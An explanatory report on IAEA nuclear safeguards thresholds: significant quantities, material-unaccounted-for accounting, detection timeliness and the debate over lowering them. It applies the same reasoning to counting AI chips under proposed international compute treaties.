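# Significant quantities and detection goals: how much missing nuclear material, or how many missing AI chips, should count as serious

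## What the thresholds are and what they are for

Nuclear safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. A state declares what it holds and inspectors measure it, but at plants that handle powders and liquids the two figures seldom match exactly. Suppose a fuel plant's records show 110 kilograms of plutonium and the measured stock is 108.8. The other 1.2 kilograms may be stuck inside the pipes, it may be a weighing error, or someone may have taken it. Raising an alarm over every such gap would cause constant false alarms, but ignoring them all would defeat the purpose of inspections. The IAEA therefore needs a figure for how much missing material is serious, another for how quickly it must detect a loss, and a way to tell a real loss from a measurement error.

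Inspectors of AI chips would face much the same problem. Researchers have proposed international limits on training the largest AI systems, with inspectors counting the specialised chips it requires. If a data centre's records list 11,500 chips and inspectors count 11,460, the 40-chip gap could be a clerical error or the start of a secret project. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this sort of question for more than sixty years, so it makes sense to begin with them.

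### Who declares what

The duty to declare comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Each party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities through an agreement with the IAEA. The standard text for these agreements is a 1972 IAEA document, INFCIRC/153. On 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements of one type or another in force with 191 states, including voluntary agreements with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

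The declaration starts with the plant operator, who keeps a ledger for each "material balance area", a plant or part of a plant where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. A national authority reports the contents of the ledgers to the IAEA. It first sends an inventory of all the material under the agreement, then reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. After each stocktaking, it also sends a statement comparing the ledger with the stock. Inspectors check these reports at the plant by examining records, weighing and sampling material, sealing containers and leaving cameras running. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).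 In 2024 it did a similar amount of work across more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

Comparing the ledger with the stock cannot reveal material that never entered the ledger. For a long time, this was the system's main weakness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. The IAEA now also uses other methods to look for undeclared material. The thresholds apply mainly to declared material.

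### The aim in paragraph 28

Under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards should provide "timely detection" when a state diverts "significant quantities" of its peaceful nuclear material, whether to make weapons or other explosives or "for purposes unknown". They should also deter states from trying, because a state that does so risks early discovery. Because the paragraph includes "purposes unknown", a removal can count as diversion even if inspectors do not find a bomb workshop or any other sign of what the material was for.

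The paragraph gives no figure for either "timely" or "significant", and neither word is among the nineteen definitions at the end of INFCIRC/153. The IAEA supplied the figures itself.

The IAEA uses the significant quantity (SQ) as its threshold for the amount of missing material. Its safeguards glossary defines an SQ as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device (IAEA, 2022). For plutonium, the SQ is 8 kilograms. This includes an allowance for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction.

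The IAEA's timeliness goal is the period within which it aims to detect an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity, meaning a removal all at once rather than in small amounts over many months. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set the goal at one month for plutonium separated from spent fuel, and longer for material that needs more work before it can be used in a weapon. In 2022 it dropped that entry from the corresponding chapter but kept a "timeliness component" in its inspection goals.

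An inspector who knows both figures still does not know whether anything is missing. For that the IAEA relies on a subtraction.

### The material balance

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory, for one accounting area over the period between two stocktakings:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of everything added, Y the sum of everything removed, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. The fuel plant with the 1.2-kilogram gap might have arrived at it like this:

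| Term | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory (PB) | 120.0 |
| Additions (X) | 300.0 |
| Removals (Y) | 310.0 |
| Book inventory (PB + X − Y) | 110.0 |
| Ending physical inventory (PE) | 108.8 |
| MUF | 1.2 |

A positive MUF is an apparent loss. If the final stocktaking had come to 111 kilograms, MUF would have been −1.0, an apparent gain. Fuel plants do not create plutonium, so a gain must come from measurement error, a mistake in the records or old residue that has worked loose from the equipment. The same causes can just as easily produce an apparent loss.

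Every term in the equation is based on measurements, and their errors combine. Whether 1.2 kilograms is a lot depends on sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that MUF would have at that plant from measurement error alone. Material left in filters and piping adds uncertainty, because staff can only estimate it from models of the equipment, and part of it may not come out until workers dismantle the plant.

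A small MUF does not prove that nothing was taken, either. Suppose the operator takes 5 kilograms and records removals of 315 kilograms instead of 310. The book inventory drops to 105, the stocktaking gives 103.8, and MUF is still 1.2, so the false entry hides the whole theft. The IAEA lists this among the concealment methods it has to plan for, along with dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection. Its inspectors therefore have to measure some of the flows and some of the stock themselves, as well as check the operator's arithmetic.

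### Items and bulk

How much a non-zero MUF means depends first on whether the material can be counted. Nuclear material is in item form when it consists of units that staff can identify one by one, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums. It is in bulk form when it is loose, as a liquid, gas or powder, or when it comes in many small pieces that nobody tracks individually, such as fuel pellets.

Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, where an inspector checks serial numbers against a list and expects no difference. According to the IAEA glossary, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in an item area, and any other value indicates a problem that needs investigating, though perhaps only an accounting mistake. Plants that convert, enrich, fabricate or reprocess material handle it in bulk, and the IAEA expects their MUF to be nonzero, so a value of exactly zero in period after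 period would be odd.

Item accounting is much the easier of the two, but it assumes that each item is what the list says it is, which counting cannot verify. If the list shows forty fuel assemblies and the pond holds forty, the count matches even if two of them are dummies. Inspectors at item facilities therefore also check each item's identity, measure its radiation without damaging it, and look for signs that someone has opened it.

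### Harm, detection and breach

There are three separate questions about missing material: how much would do harm, how much an inspector can detect, and how much breaks the agreement. Discussions of these thresholds often treat them as one question, though the answers can differ widely at the same plant.

The SQ is the IAEA's estimate of how much material a weapon needs, so it doesn't depend on how accurately a facility can measure its material. Losing a given amount is equally dangerous wherever it happens, but the chance of detecting the loss depends on measurement accuracy and on the size and type of the facility. In a store of sealed containers, anyone checking the inventory list would notice a missing container, even if it held a tenth of an SQ. At a plant that processes tonnes of plutonium a year, measurement error alone can exceed 8 kilograms, or one SQ, so that much might disappear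 without making MUF look unusual.

The IAEA's definitions of diversion and non-compliance don't specify a quantity. Diversion, under a comprehensive agreement, is the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for explosives or for purposes unknown. Non-compliance is a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. A state that takes one kilogram of plutonium for purposes unknown has therefore diverted nuclear material, whether or not anyone could have noticed and whether or not the material could be used to make a weapon. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can have small amounts exempted, up to a kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium (with the uranium weighted by its enrichment), but only if it requests the exemption. A state can also violate its agreement without removing any material, for instance by withholding design information that it owes the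 inspectors.

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA classed a discrepancy of one SQ or more as a possible anomaly, meaning an observation that diversion might explain and that inspectors have to resolve. Many such discrepancies could have innocent causes, so a gap of eight kilograms does not prove diversion. A state is still not free to lose a smaller amount, such as seven kilograms. The glossary is also a weak basis for a charge of cheating, because the IAEA states in the foreword to the 2022 edition that the glossary has no legal status and is not meant for settling disputes over definitions.

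### From kilograms to chips

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to carry out many multiplications and additions at once. Training a large AI model consists mostly of such arithmetic. The developer runs data through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly and repeats this a vast number of times on thousands of linked accelerators. The size of a training run is usually given as the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

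Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, an accelerator made by the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent is the capacity to perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, using "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't skip zeros to save time. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Running at full speed for a day, one H100-equivalent performs 989 × 10¹² × 86,400 operations, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Real training runs achieve only part of this, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

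Treaty proposals use these units because computation is a rough proxy for how capable, and so how risky, a model will be. Baker gives the example of a rule requiring developers to get advance approval from an independent safety auditor for any training run above a high compute threshold, and adds that the threshold would have to move as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could verify a ban on runs above an agreed size. In its low-tech option, which is close to nuclear practice, international inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave.

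No such treaty exists, and no international body has decided how many missing chips should count as serious, as the IAEA did when it settled on 8 kilograms of plutonium. For now, any chip threshold is either a proposal or a worked illustration, and it is only as good as its assumptions about chip speed, time and permitted FLOP.

The material balance is easy to apply to AI chips. A data centre that starts with 10,000 accelerators, receives 2,000 and ships out 500 should hold 11,500, so a count of 11,460 leaves 40 unaccounted for. Accelerators are counted as individual items, so the expected difference is zero and all 40 need an explanation. It is harder to state what the 40 could do than it would be for missing plutonium, because the computation they perform depends on how long they run, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is still a kilogram after a year. Forty H100s at full speed perform about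 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day and a hundred times that in a hundred days.

Chips can also take part in a forbidden run without leaving the building. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe a further kind of accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Although the chips themselves are items, their hours are more like a bulk material, because inspectors may never get the unverified remainder down to zero.

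The drafters of a treaty would also have to decide what counts as a breach. They could forbid only oversized training runs, in which case 40 missing chips would be evidence of a possible breach but not a breach in themselves. If they instead forbade moving a declared chip without notice, a single missing accelerator might put a state in breach even though it posed no danger.

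## Choosing the amount that matters: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235

The figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium comes from a short table in the IAEA glossary, which gives a significant quantity (SQ) for each material that could end up in a nuclear explosive. The 2022 edition has these values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
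| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 t of thorium |

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium-233 is made by irradiating thorium in a reactor. The IAEA calls plutonium, highly enriched uranium and uranium-233 "direct-use" materials because a weapon-maker would not have to enrich them or irradiate them in a reactor first. Thorium and less enriched uranium, including natural uranium, are "indirect-use" materials.

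For enriched uranium, the table counts only the uranium-235, so the weight of uranium in one SQ depends on the enrichment. At 20% enrichment or above, one SQ is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20%. Below 20%, one SQ is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, so at 19.9% it takes about 377 kilograms of uranium (75 ÷ 0.199), although the material is nearly identical to uranium at 20%. The values are also rounded, and the ten tonnes of natural uranium that the table counts as one SQ contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235, not 75.

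Each of these amounts is what someone would have to remove from a plant, including material lost in processing, and not a critical mass. If the finished weapon needs *m* kilograms and a fraction *l* is lost in processing, the state must take *m* ÷ (1 − *l*). With a loss of one quarter, a weapon that needs 6 kilograms requires taking 8. Cochran and Paine (1995) explain the plutonium figure in roughly this way in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*. They report that officials usually took five to six kilograms as the minimum for a simple first bomb, and that the IAEA added an allowance for losses.

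### Where the figures came from

In December 1966 the UN General Assembly asked for a report on the effects of nuclear weapons and on what it would cost a state to acquire them. Twelve experts from twelve countries finished the report in October 1967, and the UN published it as *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). To estimate the cost of a warhead, the experts needed to know how much nuclear material it contained. They used figures of about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium for a warhead comparable to the bombs dropped on Japan. Both figures came from a Swedish study made for the report.

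According to Cochran and Paine, the IAEA cited this document as the source of its own "threshold amounts", so a figure from a cost estimate came to be used for detecting theft. A cost estimate can use a typical amount, and a figure a few kilograms too high does little harm, but an inspector needs the smallest amount that would make a weapon, because with a higher threshold enough material for one could go missing without reaching it. The UN experts did not present 8 kilograms as a minimum, and they did not say whether it included processing losses, which the IAEA's figure is supposed to include.

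In the 1970s, the IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, took on the task of quantifying the safeguards objective in INFCIRC/153. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the group spent several years on this and decided it needed numbers for the quantity of material, the time to detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted its estimates in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms and included significant quantity (SQ) values in its first safeguards glossary in 1980.

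The experts also had in mind a state without nuclear weapons that was trying to make its first. The IAEA official Thomas Shea explained this in *On the Application of IAEA Safeguards to Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium* (Shea, 1993), when the end of the Cold War had raised the prospect of inspecting plutonium from dismantled warheads. He thought the SQ had little relevance to such material. That seems right, because a first bomb changes a state's position in a way that one more bomb does not for a state with thousands.

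Oddly, the IAEA's imagined state is very well prepared to make a weapon but not very skilled at designing one. In its inspection criteria, the IAEA assumes that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever inspectors know of its industry. In estimating how long that work would take, known as the conversion time, it assumes that the necessary plants already exist and that the state has tested its processes. But when the IAEA explained its threshold amounts, it set aside the more sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states as special cases.

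### The case for a lower figure

Thomas Cochran, a physicist, and Christopher Paine worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In August 1994, soon after German police seized smuggled plutonium believed to come from Russia, they wrote to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, asking for an eightfold cut in the significant quantities for direct-use material, to 1 kilogram for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kilograms for uranium-235.

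Their main argument goes like this:

1. A technically capable state could make a nuclear explosive from much less than 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235.
2. Safeguards must assume that the state is technically capable.
3. Therefore the SQs are too high.

They based the first premise on the history of American weapons work, and noted that much of the relevant knowledge had since reached the open literature. The US government had by then moved partway towards their view by allowing its experts to say publicly that 4 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a weapon. They supported the second premise by pointing out that the same SQs apply in every non-nuclear-weapon state under safeguards, including highly industrialised ones such as Japan and Germany. A figure based on a beginner's design suits a country with advanced engineering and a large nuclear industry poorly.

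Two further arguments do not depend on weapon design. Cochran and Paine thought it imprudent to raise the threshold to allow for losses to scrap and residue, since a state could recover much of that material. A state could also take material from several places. If five plants each lose 7 kilograms of plutonium, each loss is below the threshold, but the state has 35 kilograms, more than four SQs. They concluded that the threshold should be well below the amount in a weapon, even if everyone agreed what that amount was.

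They also compared the SQs with the quantities at which American regulators impose their strictest security and accounting rules:

| Figure | Plutonium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 | 25 |
| US Department of Energy, strictest rules, high-grade compounds and solutions | 6 | 20 |
| US Department of Energy, strictest rules, pure metal | 2 | 5 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, "formula quantity" | 2 | 5 |
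| Cochran and Paine's proposal | 1 | 3 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, adds the grams of uranium-235 to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233, and applies its strictest rules when the total reaches 5,000. Combining the materials, which the IAEA's table does not do, prevents a thief from staying under the limit by taking some of each.

The American figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they set the amounts at which a plant needs the tightest protection. A regulator might reasonably require that protection for a quantity too small for a bomb, since a thief could combine material from several thefts. So the 2-kilogram rule does not show that the US government thought 2 kilograms was enough for a weapon. The official 4-kilogram statement is better evidence, and it supports halving the SQ for plutonium rather than dividing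 it by eight.

Cochran and Paine illustrated the difference with a fuel plant that handles about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year. About 15 kilograms appears to stay behind in the equipment each year, and the operator can measure this residue only to within about 10%. The uncertainty is 1.5 kilograms after one year and 7.5 kilograms after five, when the residue has reached 75 kilograms. With an SQ of 8 kilograms, inspectors would become seriously concerned only after about five years. If the SQ were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the operator to stop the plant and clean it out.

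Cochran later also criticized the figures for indirect-use material. One SQ of uranium enriched to just under 20% contains enough uranium-235 to yield about three SQs of high-enriched uranium after further enrichment. The table is therefore lenient even by its own standard, whatever one assumes about weapon design.

### What the defenders said

In reply, IAEA spokesman David Kyd told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 1994 that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, and the members preferred the existing figures partly because of the expense of lowering them. The IAEA was then spending $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought that accounting for smaller losses could easily double that amount.

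Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, gave a more guarded formal answer. He wrote that the IAEA had reviewed the values repeatedly and each time found insufficient reason to change them, taking into account the mass of material, its isotopic make-up, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards. The cost of inspections has no bearing on how much material a weapon requires, but on Pellaud's account it has helped to keep the values unchanged.

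Pellaud also made a better argument, that detection is a continuum and not a step function, so inspections planned around 8 kilograms still have some chance of catching a smaller theft. Suppose a store holds many containers of 2 kilograms each, and inspectors check 44% of them at random. If someone has emptied four containers, taking 8 kilograms, the chance that inspectors miss all four is 0.56⁴, or about 10%, so they have about a 90% chance of catching the theft. They would have a 69% chance of catching a theft of 4 kilograms and a 44% chance of catching one of 2 kilograms. These chances are much better than none, but a state may find a 56% chance of taking 2 kilograms undetected attractive.

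The same store gives a rough idea of how much more inspection a lower threshold would require. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 4-kilogram theft, inspectors would have to check 68% of the containers, about one and a half times as many as for an 8-kilogram theft. For 2 kilograms they would have to check 90%, or about twice as many. In this example, halving the threshold less than doubles the work. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, expects a steeper increase, with inspections needed about twice as often if the plutonium SQ were halved, at an agency that is already short of money. Neither Moore nor Kyd published a detailed cost estimate, and the cost must vary with the kind of plant. Shea expected the choice of SQ to make little difference for a secure store of fixed items, because inspectors would arrange to detect the removal of any single container.

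More inspectors would not help at the bulk plants where measurement error already exceeds one SQ. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told the *New York Times* that the proposal would mean refitting every facility at a price nobody would pay, and that its hidden purpose was to end reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel. Cochran did say that the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce, but a critic's motive has no bearing on how much plutonium a weapon needs. Meigs also said that no diversion had ever taken place from a safeguarded site, but that does little to settle the dispute, which was over whether inspectors would notice one.

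Outside experts mostly took intermediate positions. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, said the plutonium figure should be cut to 4 kilograms or less if it was meant to represent a hazardous amount. William Quirk, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, thought a reduction to 4 kilograms, or to 1 or 2, was sensible if it was affordable. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, strongly disagreed with Cochran and Paine. He accepted that sophisticated designers could use less plutonium but doubted that terrorist groups could. His doubt is a fair objection to alarm over smuggled plutonium, but a weaker one to changing the SQ, because IAEA safeguards exist to detect diversion by states.

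With much of the physics conceded, the remaining disagreement is about what kind of number the SQ is. Moore holds that it is a planning figure the IAEA uses to work out what kind of inspections it needs and how often, not the minimum for a weapon or the amount in one. This matches how the advisory group presented the SQ in 1977, but it fits the wording of the glossary's definition less well. If the possibility of making an explosive cannot be excluded at 4 kilograms, it cannot be excluded at any larger amount. The definition therefore picks out a particular amount only if it means the smallest one, and on that reading 8 kilograms is too high.

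In practice, the planning figure is also used to judge how well safeguards perform. The IAEA inspects a facility so that it can conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more, and it gives that part of its goal the most weight when judging its own results, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017). The safeguards analyst Marvin Miller argued in 1990 that it was reasonable to judge the effectiveness of safeguards by whether they meet the detection goals, a view that *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits. Anyone who uses the SQ this way needs it to be right about how much material a weapon requires, and can't defend a wrong figure by saying it was only meant for planning.

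### Deriving a threshold from a harm

Although the IAEA's figures grew up piecemeal, the reasoning behind them can be set out as a procedure that would work for other things than plutonium:

1. *Name the harm.* For the SQ, this is one nuclear explosive in the hands of a state that had none.
2. *Assume a capable adversary.* Decide what skills, equipment and preparation to credit the cheat with, and apply the same assumption everywhere.
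3. *Estimate the least input.* Find the smallest amount with which that adversary could cause the harm.
4. *Add losses.* Divide by the share of the material that survives processing.
5. *Round.* The estimate is uncertain, and a figure such as 7.83 kilograms would suggest otherwise.
6. *Fix the figure by agreement.* Inspectors and states need one number that they do not reopen at every inspection.

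Most of the argument since 1994 has been about the adversary, because the adversary's assumed skill affects the threshold more than the assumed loss of material does. With the illustrative loss of one quarter, a weapon containing 6 kilograms gives a threshold of 8 kilograms. If the adversary is skilled enough to need only 4 kilograms in the weapon, the threshold drops to 5.3. Changing the assumed loss from a quarter to a fifth would lower the 8-kilogram threshold only to 7.5. Choosing which adversary to assume is partly a technical matter, but it is also a decision about how much risk to accept.

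The procedure leaves out Cochran and Paine's point that a state might take material from several places. Dividing the threshold by the number of places would account for this. For a state with five plants, 5.3 kilograms would become about 1 kilogram per plant, the same figure Cochran and Paine proposed. But the threshold would then differ from state to state, and a country would face tighter limits each time it built a plant. The IAEA has instead kept one SQ for all states and, since the early 2000s, has planned inspections for each state as a whole. Its analysts look for any sequence of steps by which a state could acquire one SQ. This helps with planning but does not make a small loss at a single plant easier to detect.

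Cost is also deliberately left off the list. It belongs in the later decision about how hard to look for the threshold amount, when a government can see what it is giving up. If cost influences the threshold, as it seems to have done with the SQ, a reader of the table cannot tell whether 8 kilograms is the amount needed for a bomb or an amount chosen to fit the budget.

The same steps would work for AI chips. The harm would be a prohibited training run, and the losses would be the computing time that chips lose to faults and waiting.

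### More than forty years without a change

The IAEA still bases its inspection goals on the values in the 1980 glossary, and the plutonium figure has not changed since the UN cost estimate of 1967. The criticism has not changed much either. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) carry the heading "Overly generous IAEA 'significant quantities'".

The IAEA has been just as slow to add materials to the table. In 1999 its Board of Governors considered neptunium and americium, two elements found in spent fuel. It judged the risk from neptunium to be considerably lower than from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium to be practically nil at the time. Neither element received an SQ. The Board instead relied on voluntary reports from states and on checks meant to confirm that the separated quantities remained too small to matter.

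With a fixed number, inspectors can compare years and countries, and engineers designing a plant know what its measurement system must achieve. A fixed number also protects the IAEA from pressure. If the SQ were open to regular revision, a state under suspicion could lobby for a higher one, and its rivals could demand a lower one for that state alone. A fixed threshold is easier to defend for plutonium than it would be for most technologies, because plutonium's physical properties do not change.

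Knowledge of how to use the material does change, and the SQ takes no account of that. This causes problems mainly outside the inspectorate, where journalists and officials divide a country's plutonium by 8 kilograms and report the answer as a number of bombs. Cochran and Paine gave the example of North Korea. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated that it had 8 to 9 kilograms of separated plutonium, enough for one or two weapons by the usual rule. Cochran and Paine thought it might be enough for five or more. A government that relied on the lower count could have underestimated the threat, even if 8 kilograms is a suitable figure for scheduling inspections.

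Publishing two numbers would avoid some of this. The IAEA could keep 8 kilograms for planning, and a separate technical panel could estimate the smallest amount that poses a danger, revising it as knowledge spreads. The difference would be public, and member states would have to decide whether to fund inspections that meet the panel's estimate.

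## Choosing the deadline for detection

The significant quantity (SQ) defines how much missing material is serious, but not how soon inspectors must detect the loss. If a state can turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, discovering the theft six months later is of limited use. The IAEA therefore sets its detection deadlines by estimating how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

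### How long a state would need

Conversion time is the estimated time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. The table lists the estimates from the IAEA glossary's 2022 edition alongside the timeliness goals from its 2001 edition.

| Starting material | Conversion time (2022) | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
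| The same materials as unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the second row, pure compounds such as plutonium oxide tend towards one week, and mixtures and scrap towards three.

These figures assume the well-prepared state mentioned earlier, which already has its plants and has tested its processes, perhaps by making dummy parts from a substitute metal. It has also made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates are short because this preparation is already done, and they cover only the time spent working on the nuclear material. A usable weapon would take somewhat longer, because the state would also have to move the material to the conversion plant, assemble the weapon and complete any later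 steps.

Cochran checked the IAEA's estimate of 7–10 days for metal against the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He reckoned that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had not produced enough uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945. Delivery to the Los Alamos laboratory took about two days, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July, so he concluded that Los Alamos had made them in nine days or less, which fits the IAEA's estimate well. The bomb was dropped on 6 August, but the eleven days after the parts left would not count as conversion time.

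He thought some of the other estimates were too long. Turning a plutonium compound into metal takes a few days with long-established chemistry, so three weeks seemed generous to him. For spent fuel, he cited an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, improvised reprocessing plant. According to the study, the plant would take four to six months to build and would produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium metal about a week after starting up. Since the IAEA assumes that the plant already exists, only that week should count, plus 7–10 days to shape the metal, for a total of about two and a half weeks. The IAEA's minimum is one month. The calculation is for a hypothetical plant and applies only to fuel that has cooled enough to handle, but it suggests that the spent-fuel estimate has little margin.

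### From conversion times to inspection dates

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and said it should roughly match the conversion time. The agency then set one timeliness goal for each broad category of material. Inspectors use these goals to decide how often to visit. Under a one-month goal, they need to check the material about once a month between the full stocktakings that close each material balance.

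The detection goals in the table only loosely match the conversion times. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the slowest conversion time, and for the unirradiated materials it is longer. A fast state could therefore finish before the deadline in every category. If it began just after an inspection, it could have finished parts about 23 days before the next one if it started with metal, two months before if it started with spent fuel, and nine months before if it started with low-enriched uranium. The next inspection could also come later than the goal. Cochran noted in 2005 that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of the IAEA's limited resources and resistance from member states.

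The 2001 edition also allowed longer deadlines for some states. To qualify, a state needed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places, and the IAEA had to have concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This follows from the assumptions behind conversion time, because a state with no secret conversion plant has to spend months building one before it can use stolen material. The longer deadline is therefore only as sound as the IAEA's conclusion that no such plant exists, and finding hidden plants has historically been the weakest part of its work.

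The IAEA later began planning inspections state by state, which it calls the state-level approach, and this changed what the deadline refers to. Its analysts consider the paths a state could take to an SQ, such as diverting spent fuel, secretly reprocessing it at a declared plant, and making metal at a hidden site. The 2022 glossary therefore defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on such a path, for instance the time from the diversion to the end of the path. The IAEA also sets performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

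A performance target is a more complete goal than a deadline alone because it includes a probability of detection. A 90% chance of detection within two months may be better than a 20% chance within one. But the state-level plans are internal documents, so outsiders can no longer look up a state's deadline in a glossary and check whether inspectors met it.

However, the IAEA was still using the old figures in July 2025, when it wrote to Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for high-enriched uranium was one month. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to its Board of Governors, mentions the letter and treats "timeliness goals" and "performance targets" as the same thing.

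### When a monthly check comes too late

Cochran found it puzzling that the IAEA accepts a conversion time of 7–10 days for metal and then gives itself a month to notice the loss. A state that knows when inspectors are coming can take the metal the day after they leave. It could have the weapon parts ready by the tenth day, and the inspectors would not return until the thirtieth.

Defenders of the monthly interval can answer that inspectors also leave seals on containers and cameras in the rooms, which a thief would have to tamper with or get around. These make the next visit more likely to reveal a theft, but they don't make the visit happen sooner. They shorten the delay only if they send their data to the IAEA as events happen, which some states do not permit. Where states do permit it, the IAEA could learn of a broken seal the same day.

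Unannounced or short-notice visits help in a different way, by taking away the state's choice of a safe moment. Suppose inspectors arrive at random times, on average once every *T* days, and always notice a missing SQ when they come. The chance that they arrive within *t* days of a theft is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

With *T* = 30 and *t* = 10, this probability is about 28%. On a fixed monthly schedule, a state that times its theft well faces no chance of a visit during those ten days, so the same number of inspections is more effective when the dates are random. But 28% is still low, and raising it to 90% would require random inspections about every four days on average, or some 84 a year. About 37 visits a year at fixed ten-day intervals would catch every such theft by the tenth day, though perhaps only on the day the parts were finished.

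The other part of the defence is that even late detection may deter theft. A government considering a theft has to weigh the likelihood of discovery within weeks, when it would have at most a few weapons and would face the reaction of other states. This is plausible, and deterrence is one of the stated objectives of safeguards. But the IAEA describes the deterrent effect as "essentially non-quantifiable", so nobody can show that it makes up for the missing twenty days. Deterrence is also likely to be weakest for a government that wants the weapon badly enough to accept being caught.

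### Noticing in time to act

Cochran's second criticism is harder to answer. He argued that both the conversion time and the one-month goal are far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon. He thought IAEA staff would not even have time to report to the Board of Governors and the Board to report to the UN Security Council.

His two complaints seem to pull in opposite directions, since he calls the one-month goal longer than the conversion time and yet shorter than the time needed for diplomacy. They concern two different intervals. If *C* is the time the state needs, *D* the delay before anyone notices and *R* the time other governments need to respond effectively, they can stop the weapon only if

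*D* + *R* < *C*

More frequent inspections reduce only *D*. Suppose that *C* is 10 days and a response takes 60. Cutting *D* from 30 days to one still leaves a total of 61 days, about six times *C*. For spent fuel with a conversion time of 90 days, the same cut would bring the total from 90 days to 61, leaving 29 days to spare. At least as a way of stopping the weapon, faster detection helps a good deal with the spent fuel but very little when *C* is 10 days.

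Governments can also reduce *R* by agreeing on a response in advance, or increase *C* by keeping less material in forms that a state can convert quickly. Transport and assembly, which the IAEA's definition omits, help a little by adding days, but not months, to the time before a weapon is ready.

For states with large stocks of separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium, the timeliness goal is best understood as a rule for scheduling inspections. If inspectors have access, it limits how long a loss can go unnoticed, but it does not guarantee that anyone can reverse the loss.

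### Iran's uranium since June 2025

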